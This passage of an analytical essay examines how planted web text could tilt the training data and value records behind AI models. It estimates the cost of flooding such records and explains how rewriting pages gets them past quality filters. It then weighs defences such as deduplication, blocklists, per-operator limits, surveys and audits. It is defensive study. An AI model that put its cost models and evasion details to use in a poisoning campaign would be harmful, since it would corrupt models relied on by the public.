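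Ceron and colleagues call this an association. The 0.88 figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because each correlation is calculated from only eight issues. The pretraining datasets also express very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96 between datasets. A model would therefore match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own, so the figure can't show that a model got its opinions from its own training data. To test that, researchers would have to train models on datasets with opposing stances.

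Balancing left and right in Dolma 3, a mostly English dataset, would require adding right-leaning documents equal to about 1.7 per cent of the dataset. In CulturaX, a similar share of Chinese pages, 1.64 per cent, share passages with media coordinated by a government that controls its press.

Dolma 3's leftward lean could have arisen without anyone planning it, since people who write a lot online may be further left than people who don't. A curator who wanted to correct it would need surveys of the population's political views.

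### Whether post-training makes the tilt irrelevant

An AI developer could object that planted text doesn't matter much, because post-training decides how a finished assistant talks. Decent evidence supports that view. Most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted disappeared after ordinary chat training. When Waight and colleagues translated their post-training examples into Chinese, the scripted news had less effect on the model's answers. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), which covers 88,110 responses from 11 models, reports that models trained to follow instructions generally lean further left than those without such training, though its measures of bias were often unstable.

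A developer's choices can also affect a model's answers more than the language of the question does. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company subject to Chinese rules, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99 per cent of Waight and colleagues' questions, in both languages. The comparison can't separate the effects of the company's post-training from those of its choice of data, but the gap is wider than any between two languages within one of the commercial models.

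Other results count against the objection. The commercial models that answered more warmly in Chinese had all been post-trained. So had the models in which Tice and colleagues' good examples still made a 25-point difference. In OLMo 3, the opinions leaned the same way before and after post-training, and the correlation with the data was 0.91 for the base model and 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. Tice and colleagues also cite Ji and colleagues, who found that models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining when training continues.

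The evidence suggests that post-training can change almost any attitude that a developer notices and tries to change, but leaves many others roughly where pretraining put them. Few developers are likely to have checked, for example, how favorably their models describe Turkmenistan's parliament in Turkmen.

The objection has a more basic problem when the text in question is a snapshot of values. It assumes that the developer has some independent idea of the right answer to train towards. But the purpose of the snapshot is to supply that idea. Suppose post-training moves a model a fraction k of the way from its pretrained attitude to the attitude that the developer's standard calls for. Then

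final tilt = (1 − k) × tilt from pretraining + k × tilt in the standard

Suppose pretraining leaves a model 10 points too favourable to some government, and k is 0.8. With an untilted standard, post-training cuts the error to 2 points. If the developer takes the standard from a snapshot with the same 10-point tilt, the error stays at 10 points however thorough the post-training is. Cleaning the pretraining data to reduce its tilt to 2 points would then lower the final error only to 8.4 points. More effective post-training makes the outcome depend more on the snapshot.

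Instead of copying a standard straight from web pages, developers could have people read the material, discuss it and write a short document, as AI companies do now. Those people would probably notice if the material praised a dictator. They would be less likely to notice if it made care homes sound a little kinder than most families think they are. Where the writers overrule the snapshot, the assistant follows their judgement, which the snapshot was supposed to keep in check.

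A skewed snapshot can mislead even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a company makes its assistant even-handed about the Chinese government when it answers in Chinese. A reviewer later checks whether the assistant's values have drifted by comparing its answers with a 2022 snapshot. The answers look far more critical than the snapshot, so the reviewer reports that something has corrupted the assistant. If the company then changes it to match the snapshot, the assistant will go back to repeating the scripts.

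## Estimating what it costs to tilt a record

The chain of care homes in the earlier example would want to know what a campaign costs before publishing anything. A snapshot-taker needs the same estimate to judge which parts of a record are worth attacking.

Suppose a snapshot contains n genuine documents on whether families should look after ageing parents at home, and a share p of them say yes (view A). The chain publishes pages for the opposite view, B, and m of them reach the snapshot. View A's share falls to

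share of A = pn / (n + m)

To cancel A's majority, the chain has to bring that share down to one half, which takes

m = n(2p − 1)

Here m is A's lead over B, counted in documents. With 10,000 genuine documents and p at 70 per cent, A leads by 7,000 to 3,000, so m is 4,000. With ten million documents and the same split, m is 4 million.

A flooder may settle for a smaller shift. Reducing A's share to a target t takes n(p/t − 1) planted documents. In the smaller case, moving it from 70 to 65 per cent takes about 770, less than a fifth of the number needed to cancel the majority. A reviewer would also be much less likely to notice the change.

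The total bill is

bill = cm/s + F

where c is the cost of producing and publishing one page, s is the survival rate, and F covers the hosting and labour that don't depend on the number of pages.

### How many pages survive

A page has to reach the crawl and then get through cleaning, so s is the product of two rates.

The Pravda network gives a rough value for the first. The earlier estimate was that at most one in six of the English-language site's articles had reached Common Crawl by November 2025. That estimate used DFRLab's article count from April, and the network kept growing after that. Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* puts the network's total at 5,089,708 articles on 8 August, up from about 3.7 million in April. If the English site grew in proportion, it had about 355,000 articles by August, and at most 11 per cent of them had reached Common Crawl by November.

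For the second rate, *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-language model for phones, gives document counts for each cleaning step on one Common Crawl release. Filtering and duplicate removal left 1.87 million of 19.2 million German documents, or about 10 per cent. The project then scored the remaining text for quality, and kept 48 per cent of the words at the loosest threshold and 4 per cent at the strictest. A developer who set a strict threshold could therefore make s many times smaller.

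*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open Olmo 3 models, gives a lower figure for English. The models' builders started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. Filters left 38.8 billion, duplicate removal left 9.7 billion, and 3.15 billion, or 1.2 per cent of the original number, ended up in the final training mix. That percentage understates the odds for any one page, because a page that Common Crawl saved ten times counts as ten documents at the start and at most one at the end. If all the duplicates were repeat captures, about 5 per cent of distinct pages would have survived. The filters also removed everything that wasn't in English, so an English page's chance of surviving would be higher than that.

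Cleaning doesn't necessarily make a flood more expensive. If G is the number of genuine pages people published on the question and s_g is their survival rate, then n = s_g × G, and the number of pages the flooder has to publish is

m/s = G(2p − 1) × s_g/s

A filter that removes 90 per cent of both genuine and planted pages leaves this number unchanged. A filter protects the record only if it removes planted pages at a higher rate than genuine ones. One that keeps polished articles more often than rambling blogs may even make the flood cheaper.

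### What a page costs to produce

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses reported wages and quotas at Russian troll farms to estimate what propagandists pay for text. Staff earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and wrote between 5 and 25 posts in that time, so a short post written by a person costs between $0.06 and $1.91, with a mean of $0.44.

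Musser assumed 40 tokens per post. If writing time rises in proportion to length, paying a person to write a 1,000-token web page (roughly 750 words) would cost about $11. At the 2023 prices Musser cites, GPT-4 would write the page for $0.06 and GPT-3.5 for $0.002.

Most campaigns would want somebody to check the pages. Adapted from Musser's model, the cost of each usable page is

(h/a + k) / u

where h is the cost of writing the page by hand, a is how many times faster a person can review a page than write one, k is the model's charge, and u is the share of its pages that are good enough to use. Musser tried values of a from 2 to 10. With a at 6 and u at 60 per cent, a reviewed page costs about $3.

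These are the values used in the rest of the estimate:

| Value | Where it comes from | What is assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s = 0.1% | Pravda's crawl rate × the share kept in *Olmo 3* | That both rates apply to other floods |
| s = 1% | Pravda's crawl rate × the share kept in *From Data to Device* | The same |
| s = 10% | The share kept in *From Data to Device* | That the crawler saves every page |
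| c = $0.002 | GPT-3.5's price in 2023 | Page length; that the price still holds; no checking |
| c = $0.06 | GPT-4's price in 2023 | The same |
| c = $3 | Musser's wages and review model | Page length, review speed and usable share |

### The bill for two questions

This is the cost of cancelling a 70 per cent majority among 10,000 documents, before hosting and fixed labour:

| Cost per page | 10% survive | 1% survive | 0.1% survive |
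| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.002 | $80 | $800 | $8,000 |
| $0.06 | $2,400 | $24,000 | $240,000 |
| $3 | $120,000 | $1.2 million | $12 million |

For ten million documents, every figure is a thousand times larger, so the middle estimate rises from $24,000 to $24 million.

The table's range is very wide because the estimates of c and s are so rough, so $24,000 is not a reliable price for tilting a record. The comparison between the two questions is much more reliable because it doesn't depend on c or s, as long as each has the same value for both questions.

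Fixed costs matter more for the smaller question. Two people paid at the top of Musser's wage range would together cost about $38,000 for a year of 2,000 hours each. With an assumed $10,000 for hosting, the fixed cost F is $48,000, twice the middle estimate for the pages themselves. The same two people could probably flood the record on many small questions. If they handled 50, the total cost per question would fall from $72,000 to about $25,000. A care-home company hiring in London or Chicago would pay much higher wages.

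For the larger question, the number of pages is a bigger obstacle than the money. If 1 per cent of pages survive, the flooder has to publish 400 million. The whole Pravda network added articles at a rate of about 4.5 million a year between April and August 2025. At that rate, publishing enough pages would take nearly 90 years for the larger question and about a month for the smaller one. Common Crawl reports 2.14 billion pages for its August 2026 release. If the crawler saved a tenth of the 400 million in one release of that size, those 40 million pages about ageing parents would make up almost 2 per cent of it, and an auditor could hardly overlook them.

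### What 8.5 million fake comments cost

A well-documented American case shows what it actually cost to tilt a written record of public opinion. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited public comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. According to the summary of the subsequent state investigation in Arbel (2021), *New York Attorney General*, nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the FCC received were fake.

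Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million, or about $0.49 per comment, on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, all supporting repeal. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. According to Common Dreams (2021), the group's members include AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast, but the investigators' report doesn't directly name the companies that paid.

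The group paid the $0.49 to marketing firms to recruit real supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes, so it doesn't measure the cost of faking a comment. Nearly all of the firms invented the responses instead and attached names and addresses they already had, and one used details stolen in a data breach. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, presumably for very little money. Investigators couldn't trace a further 1.6 million pro-neutrality comments.

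The two floods nearly balanced, with about 9.3 million fake comments for the rules and 8.5 million against, but they left only about 4.2 million genuine comments out of 22 million. Support for net neutrality in the full record would have been 42 per cent if every genuine commenter had opposed it and 61 per cent if every one had supported it, so the docket was a very poor measure of public opinion.

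The fake comments were discovered because they included personal details that could be checked. An essay on an anonymous website gives an auditor much less to check. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* recounts that a Pew Research Center analysis found many comments that seemed to include false or misleading information about the sender, and that New York's attorney general then opened an investigation. The investigation's findings came out in May 2021, long after the FCC had repealed the net neutrality rules.

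There is little sign that the comments changed the FCC's decision. A campaign planning document described them as "cover" for a repeal the agency had already proposed. The repeal went through even though a bipartisan majority of Americans opposed it, according to Techdirt's *NY AG Proves Broadband Industry Funded Phony Public Support* (2021).

The penalties fell on the suppliers. Three marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, and Insurance Journal (2023) reports another $615,000 from three more. Together, these penalties exceed what the industry group spent. But investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, and concluded that the companies had broken no law. A sponsor who can leave the risk to contractors can therefore budget little for penalties.

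The comment system also accepted millions of fakes, so s, the share that survived, was close to 100 per cent. At the 1 per cent used in the middle estimate, the same $0.49 per comment would come to $49 per surviving comment.

A more recent dispute involved far fewer comments. In June 2025, air-quality regulators in Southern California voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. They usually receive only a handful on an agenda item. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the messages to CiviClick, an advocacy software firm hired by a public affairs consultant. Nobody has disclosed who paid or how much. At the net neutrality campaign's price per comment, 20,000 comments would cost under $10,000.

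It isn't certain that these comments were fake. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the regulator's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two had sent the messages and three knew nothing about them. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in the campaign. The board also had other reasons to hesitate, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue. The case does show how few messages can dominate a record that normally holds a handful, and how hard it is to establish afterwards whether they were genuine.

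### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that nobody removes the flood. If an auditor has a probability d of finding and deleting it, the flooder has to spend an average of

bill / (1 − d)

for each success. With d at 90 per cent, the middle estimate for the smaller question rises from $24,000 to $240,000, which a government or a large company could still afford. The risk of detection also grows with the size of the flood, so it adds more to the cost of tilting a large question. A cap on how much text any one operator can contribute would raise the bill further.

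Equal floods from rival sides pull a record towards an even split, which favours the minority view. If each side plants 4,000 documents among 10,000 genuine ones, A's share falls from 70 to 61 per cent. To reach one half, B's side must plant 8,000 documents in total, 4,000 to match A's flood and 4,000 to offset A's original lead.

People may also write more in reply. Suppose each surviving planted document provokes g genuine ones that also reach the snapshot, and a share q of those favours A. The flooder then needs

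m = n(2p − 1) / [1 − g(2q − 1)]

With one reply for every five planted documents and 90 per cent of replies favouring A, the number of planted documents needed rises from 4,000 to about 4,760. If there are enough replies per planted document, B never catches up. But replies written after the cutoff don't count, so a flood that appears just before the cutoff faces little opposition.

Genuine writers can also spread a flood at no cost to its operator. ISD found 919 outside websites that linked to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025. Some may have been criticising the articles, but any that repeated their claims added to the flood.

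Duplicate removal can work in a flooder's favour too. When the *Olmo 3* team found a group of nearly identical documents, they kept the one with the latest crawl date. An altered copy of a genuine page could therefore replace the original, taking a document away from A while adding one for B. If every planted page did this, cancelling A's majority would take

m = n(p − 1/2)

or 2,000 documents in the smaller case, half the usual number. A curator can close this gap by keeping the earliest copy.

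The formula also leaves out expired domains, where $60 a year was once enough to control 0.01 per cent of a dataset.

The largest omission is how a change in the record affects a model. Ceron and colleagues found only an association between the two, so moving a record by 20 points might not move a model as much. Some planted behaviours depend on the number of documents instead of their share, and post-training can hide or remove others.

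Developers also give documents unequal weight. The *Olmo 3* mix contains only 55 per cent as much ordinary web text as its builders had collected, but it repeats their specialist maths pages about four and a half times. A planted page in a favoured source could count as much as eight pages in an ordinary one. None of this applies to an archive that people search directly, where the share of pages matters only as far as the search tool or the reader relies on that share.

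### Which questions are cheap to tilt

Ceron and colleagues sampled 194,335 documents from RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, and counted how many supported or opposed each of eight broad policies. Their counts allow a more realistic estimate than the invented ten million. The absolute value of their stance score equals 2p − 1 in the formula, so multiplying it by n gives the number of planted documents needed.

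The table scales three of those issues up to the 3.15 billion web documents in the *Olmo 3* mix. This scaling is rough because it applies one corpus's proportions to another's size. The table also includes the two worked cases and an invented question with only 50 genuine pages. The cost estimates use the middle values, $0.06 a page and 1 per cent survival, and leave out fixed costs.

| Question | Genuine documents | Majority share | Planted documents needed | Bill |
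| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New moral question (invented) | 50 | 70% | 20 | $120 |
| Smaller worked case | 10,000 | 70% | 4,000 | $24,000 |
| Restricting migration | 8.3 million | 54% | 750,000 | $4.5 million |
| Law and order | 26 million | 57% | 3.5 million | $21 million |
| Larger worked case | 10 million | 70% | 4 million | $24 million |
| Environmental protection | 17 million | 79% | 10 million | $60 million |

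A question takes the most planted documents to tilt when many people have written about it and mostly agree. A large number of documents gives less protection when opinion is closely divided. Law and order has more documents than environmental protection, but cancelling its majority would take about a third as many planted documents. The migration figure is especially uncertain because the sample contained only 280 documents against restrictions and 234 in favour. Based on sampling error alone, it could be anywhere from about 25,000 to 1.5 million.

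Questions with few documents are cheap to tilt under almost any assumptions. Even if each page cost $3 and only 0.1 per cent of pages survived, tilting the question with 50 genuine pages would cost $60,000. With so few pages, though, the result depends heavily on luck. If the flooder puts all the pages on one website, a filter that blocks the site removes them all.

Broad topics also contain specific questions that few documents address, such as whether a court should let an AI system recommend a death sentence. A flooder who wants to influence what future assistants advise on that question can ignore the millions of other pages about capital punishment. A snapshot-taker should therefore count documents for each specific question in each language, because a total for the whole topic can make a weakly protected question look safe.

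## Weighting and filtering the record

Suppose the chain of care homes has paid for its flood. The record on ageing parents now holds 10,000 genuine documents, 7,000 of them in favour of care at home (view A), and 4,000 planted documents for view B. The chain has spread the planted documents across 150 domains, about 27 on each. A's share has fallen from 70 per cent to 50 per cent. A curator can remove suspect documents or give them less weight, but every way of doing this also removes or reduces the weight of some honest writers' documents.

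### Removing duplicates

Duplicate removal comes first because it takes little compute and doesn't require judging opinions. How much it removes depends on where the software looks for copies. FineWeb's builders remove duplicates within each Common Crawl release but not between releases, so an article saved in five releases can appear five times. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* counts 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb, but only 58 million would have remained if the builders had removed duplicates across the whole corpus. A curator should therefore look for copies across every crawl in the snapshot.

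Duplicate filters that compare whole documents miss text planted inside other people's pages. Graf and colleagues simulated this by replacing real comments on crawled web pages with short planted ones. Adding a duplicate filter didn't change how many planted comments survived, presumably because each was in a different page. *TildeOpen LLM* also compares paragraphs, which should catch a comment pasted word for word across many sites but won't catch one that a language model has reworded each time.

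People also express what they value by repeating shared words. If 10,000 parishioners post the same prayer, or 10,000 nurses post the same open letter, deduplication software keeps only one copy. The curator can avoid most of this loss by storing the number of copies, and who published them, with the remaining copy.

### Blocklists

A curator can use a blocklist to remove everything from sites that an investigator has already linked to a campaign. This works well against a known network's listed sites but does little about copies elsewhere. As the Chinese case showed, most copies of state media are on domains that no list of official outlets includes.

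The choice of list also matters. *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset of unreliable websites, merges two open lists, one with 825 domains and one with 2,040. Only 193 domains appear on both, so a curator who blocks just those removes far fewer sites than one who blocks all 2,672 domains in the merged list. The compilers may not have reviewed the sites on each other's lists, so the small overlap doesn't prove that they disagree. When they do label a site differently, *CRED-1* adopts the harsher rating. One of the lists also includes satire sites, which a curator would remove along with propaganda unless they checked for them.

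Besides blocking domains, TildeOpen's developers sorted their Russian-language documents into 200 topic clusters and removed those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. They argue that the text that remains online is one-sided because Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison and suppresses dissent from the state's position on LGBT rights.

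That is a fair description of the problem, and removing the text may suit a company that doesn't want its model to repeat propaganda. But it would be a mistake in a record of values, because it deletes what Russians wrote against the war along with what they wrote for it, and leaves little Russian testimony on the subjects where outsiders most need it. The developers concede that they may have lost public discussion on forums. They also haven't measured whether the filtering worked, and warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. Someone taking a snapshot of the record would do better to keep such text and label it as written under threat of prosecution.

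### What quality filters let through

Quality classifiers usually score text by its similarity to a chosen set of examples, and model builders discard whatever falls below a threshold. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training data, rebuilt the filter used for Google's PaLM model. The filter used Wikipedia, books and a collection of web pages called OpenWebText as good examples and ordinary Common Crawl pages as bad ones, without regard to who wrote a text or why.

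A flooder can therefore get past such a filter by changing a document's style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. Three widely used classifiers gave the rewritten versions higher scores on average. At the usual threshold, roughly 5 to 7 per cent of documents went from rejected to accepted. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested, and the filter also favoured some areas, such as science, over others. The care-home chain can pay for such rewriting, which a retired nurse with a blog is unlikely to think of.

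There is little direct evidence of how well filters catch propaganda. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5 per cent of the pages with planted comments passed the filters after text extraction, compared with 7.2 per cent of pages with real comments. If a flood and genuine text survived at those rates, the flooder would have to publish about 1.3 times as many pages to reach the same share of the text as with no filter. The classifier scores the whole page, so a planted comment can pass because the article above it is respectable.

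*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested filters on toxic text, which is different from propaganda but has been studied more. A quality classifier trained on OpenWebText kept 55 per cent of all sentences but 69.3 per cent of those that other methods had flagged as harmful, so harmful sentences made up a larger share of the text after filtering. Neither study measured how much known propaganda a filter removes. The 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb had all passed its filters, but nobody has reported how many others the filters rejected.

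The filters also discard a lot of ordinary writing. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reproduced one standard set of filters, which left 13 per cent of the text. Carlini and colleagues, who want better defences against poisoning, quote a warning by Birhane and others that filters are "likely to censor and erase marginalized experiences". Graf and colleagues propose, among other defences, stripping comments from pages before training. This would stop the attack they describe, but it would also remove the opinions of people who have no website of their own.

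A company training a model accepts these losses to get a better model. Even that trade may be less necessary than it seems, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* finds pretraining surprisingly resilient to low-quality text. For an archive of values, there is hardly any reason to score quality, and removing pages that contain no readable prose should be enough.

### Limits per operator

A limit on how much any one source can contribute looks like a more direct answer to flooding. But if the curator allows 50 documents per domain, the care-home chain loses nothing, because none of its 150 domains holds that many. If an investigator traces all 150 to a single operator, the same limit leaves 50 planted documents, and A's share is

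7,000 / (10,000 + 50) = 69.7 per cent

as long as no genuine source exceeds the limit. If the investigator finds only some of the domains, the curator recovers only part of the difference:

| Planted domains traced to the operator | Planted documents left | A's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4,000 | 50.0% |
| Half | 2,050 | 58.1% |
| Four in five | 850 | 64.5% |
| All | 50 | 69.7% |

The protection therefore depends on the attribution, and a stricter limit is a poor substitute for it. A limit of five documents per domain would still leave 750 planted documents, and it would remove text from every genuine site with more than five. The chain could also get all 4,000 planted documents back in by spreading them over 800 domains.

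Gentler formulas have the same weakness. Suppose a source with n documents counts as √n instead of n. An operator who puts all n on one domain gets a weight of √n, while one who divides them evenly among k domains gets

k × √(n/k) = √(kn)

Under this rule, 4,000 documents get a total weight of 63 if they are all on one domain and 775 if they are spread evenly across 150. Any rule under which influence grows more slowly than output gives operators a reason to split their output across domains, so it works only if somebody can identify which domains belong to the same operator.

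A limit is most likely to exclude people who share a domain with strangers. A blogging service or a forum for carers may host thousands of unrelated writers, and a limit of 50 would exclude nearly all of them. The curator can count authors instead of domains on such sites, but a flooder can easily invent author names. Mistaken attribution does less harm under a limit than under a blocklist. If a curator wrongly decides that two hospices with the same web designer are one operator, the hospices have to share 50 places, but neither is removed entirely.

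### Medians, trimmed averages and agreement

Some averages are designed to withstand bad data. Suppose the curator scores each source from 0 (entirely for B) to 1 (entirely for A). The median is the middle score. A trimmed average leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest.

If 100 genuine sources score between 0.6 and 0.8, with an average of 0.7, and ten planted sources score 0, the overall average falls to 0.64. The median barely moves, because it is still the score of a genuine source. Trimming a tenth of the sources from each end removes the bottom 11, including all ten planted ones. But trimming leaves some planted sources in once they exceed the trimmed share, and once they outnumber the genuine ones, the median is a planted score. A flooder can also avoid trimming by writing milder pages, such as ones that score 0.55, which would lower the average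 without looking extreme.

This works in the example because the genuine sources roughly agree, but on most moral questions they don't. In the care-home record, each document is either for A or for B. Even before the flood, the median is A, which does not reflect the 3,000 documents for B. Trimming a tenth from each end of that unattacked record raises A's share from 70 to 75 per cent, and trimming 30 per cent from each end removes the genuine minority entirely.

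These averages do not stop the flood either. With 4,000 planted documents, the record is evenly split, and removing equal numbers from both ends leaves it evenly split. The planted documents make up only 29 per cent of the record, but one more would move the median to B. Where opinion is divided, the median stays at A only until the flood cancels A's lead, so it protects A no better than an ordinary count of documents. Robust averages are more useful for measuring something like the tone of newspapers towards a government, where a few outlets lie far from the rest.

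Another approach is to trust a view only when several independent sources express it. This stops a single operator if the curator has already grouped that operator's sites together. An experiment in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* gives some idea of its other effects. Researchers asked four language models who owns various disputed territories and gave them state media articles to consult. Answers varied less between languages when the articles came from every claimant country than when they came only from the country whose language the question was in. Pooling the articles thus reduced the models' dependence on any one government, but it also led to the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, so the answers were no more accurate by that measure.

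For values, the greater danger is to small communities. About 6.8 per cent of the Māori pages in FineWeb's multilingual corpus come from state-funded media, all of it editorially independent. A language with so few publishers may have only one or two places where a view can appear, so a curator who required five independent sources would exclude that view.

### When reputable sites refuse crawlers

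The record can also become skewed if some kinds of sites block AI crawlers more than others. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, against 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had been 23 per cent in September 2023.

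For a text snapshot, the most important crawler is Common Crawl's. In May 2025, 48 per cent of reputable sites barred it, compared with 3 per cent of misinformation sites. If sites that refuse publish about as much as sites that don't, and the crawler obeys, the ratio of misinformation pages to reputable pages in the crawl becomes

old ratio × (1 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 1.9 × old ratio

The study relied on one organisation's ratings, mostly of English-language sites, and the team didn't check what any training dataset contains. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, but some sites refuse them outright. The two groups were more alike in this respect, with about a quarter of each refusing to return the page when the researchers' crawler identified itself as Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

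However, evidence from the crawls supports the same conclusion. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* divides state media into government-controlled outlets and editorially independent ones, such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. Most of the rise came in two jumps. In 2016 the share rose from about 40 to about 60 per cent because pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. From late 2024 it rose from about 60 to 93 per cent, as pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while pages from controlled ones changed far less. The team attributes only the second jump to publishers opting out. These figures apply 2025 ratings to every year; with 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent. State media of both kinds make up only about 0.2 per cent of the English pages, so the effect on the whole record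 is small, but it could be large on foreign policy.

Publishers that bar crawlers have done nothing wrong, and a curator shouldn't override their refusal. One remedy is to give the remaining reputable sites more weight, about 1.9 times as much if 48 per cent have left. This assumes that the newspapers that stayed resemble those that left, which is doubtful because a subscription paper may have different readers and writers from a free one. Buying licences is better if the curator can afford them. An early cutoff avoids most of the problem, since under 5 per cent of the reputable sites barred Common Crawl even in September 2023.

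### Checking the record against people

Filters and weights work on pages, and a flooder can always make more pages. Surveys count people instead, so if the organisers draw names from an address list or a population register and confirm who is answering, a campaign can change the result only by impersonating or persuading thousands of individuals. Panels that anyone can join online offer much less protection, because software can fill in the forms.

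A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people in which 70 per cent favour care at home has a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 2.8 percentage points

In the flooded record, A's share is 50 per cent, 20 points below its share in the survey. That gap alone doesn't prove tampering, because people who write a lot may hold different views from people who don't. The curator first needs to know how much the record usually differs from surveys. Suppose that on 40 questions with no sign of a flood, the gaps average zero and have a standard deviation of 7 points. A gap of 20 points is then nearly three standard deviations from the average and deserves an investigation. This check would miss a careful flooder who moved A's share only from 70 to 65 per cent.

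Weighting the record to match the survey corrects the balance between the two sides but not the content of the documents. After the flood there are 7,000 documents on each side, so counting each B document as three-sevenths of a document restores the 70–30 split. The planted documents still make up 57 per cent of the documents on B's side, so a model or reader that consults the record to learn why some families choose a care home would mostly find the chain's reasons. Correcting the content requires someone to identify the planted documents.

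For a past cutoff, the curator can use only questions that pollsters asked at the time. Surveys also miss some people. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population supplies about ten of 1,000 respondents, too few to measure the group's views. People who distrust officials may not answer, and people in a dictatorship may not answer honestly.

New moral questions are harder still, because respondents may never have thought about them. A deliberative panel, like the citizens' assemblies that Leike starts from, suits these questions better. But each panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while tilting the record on a question with 50 genuine pages might cost $120. Curators cannot afford a panel for every question that is cheap to attack, so they would have to reserve panels for the few where a wrong answer would do the most damage. Whoever writes a panel's briefing papers also gains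 some influence over its conclusions.

### Who decides what counts as a flood

DFRLab sees a clear defence against poisoned training data, in which auditors examine important archives such as Common Crawl and developers filter out the harmful material. This approach is persuasive for the Pravda network, whose operators copy propaganda by machine, but it is much harder to apply when real people organise to add text to the record.

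A farmers' union might ask its 10,000 members to write about raising animals for food before the cutoff, and offer them a template. Their pages would share phrases, link to the same website and appear in the same fortnight. An agency that invented 10,000 farmers would produce much the same pattern. A limit of 50 documents per operator would cut either campaign to 50 documents, which is about right for the agency but very unfair to the union, whose members are real people. The union could argue that the effort of organising is evidence of how much its members care. People with no union, such as migrant workers in slaughterhouses, could answer that a record of values shouldn't favour people who are already organised.

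It seems fairest to count each of the union's members as a person, after checking a sample of them, but to treat the union's template as one text. But verification requires people to attach their names to their opinions, which a gay teenager or a dissident may not dare to do.

Whoever settles such cases has at least as much power as a flooder. In the original record, A has 7,000 documents and B has 3,000. Planting 4,000 B documents cancels A's lead, and so does deleting 4,000 A documents. Deletion costs nothing and leaves no planted page for an investigator to find. It needn't look political either, since a quality threshold that happened to keep 30 per cent of A's documents and 70 per cent of B's would leave 2,100 on each side.

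Curators should publish their filtering rules before anyone sees how the rules affect the results. Flooders can read published rules too, and could evade a limit of 50 documents per domain by posting 49 on each. This hardly matters for a past cutoff, because nobody can add text to the stored copies any more. For a future cutoff, the curator can publish a hash of the exact thresholds in advance and reveal the thresholds after the cutoff, which proves that nobody changed them in between.

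Outside auditors need the excluded documents as well as the rules. They could read 400 excluded and 400 retained documents on a question and compare how many favour each view. Samples of that size would usually reveal a difference of ten percentage points. A difference wouldn't by itself show that the curator was biased, since if the curator had correctly removed the care-home flood, almost all the excluded documents would favour B. The auditors would have to check the reason recorded for each exclusion, so the curator has to log these reasons from the start.

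Auditors can also be captured, so several organisations should make snapshots separately. If three of them put A's share at 68, 70 and 50 per cent, the median is 68, and one corrupt or careless curator can't move it below the lower of the other two figures. When honest curators differ because they drew the line between advocacy and flooding in different places, publishing the range is more truthful than choosing one figure. But three snapshots built from Common Crawl with the same blocklist would agree even where they were wrong, because they would share the same errors. At least one of the organisations should therefore run its own crawl, and the organisations should depend on different governments and funders.
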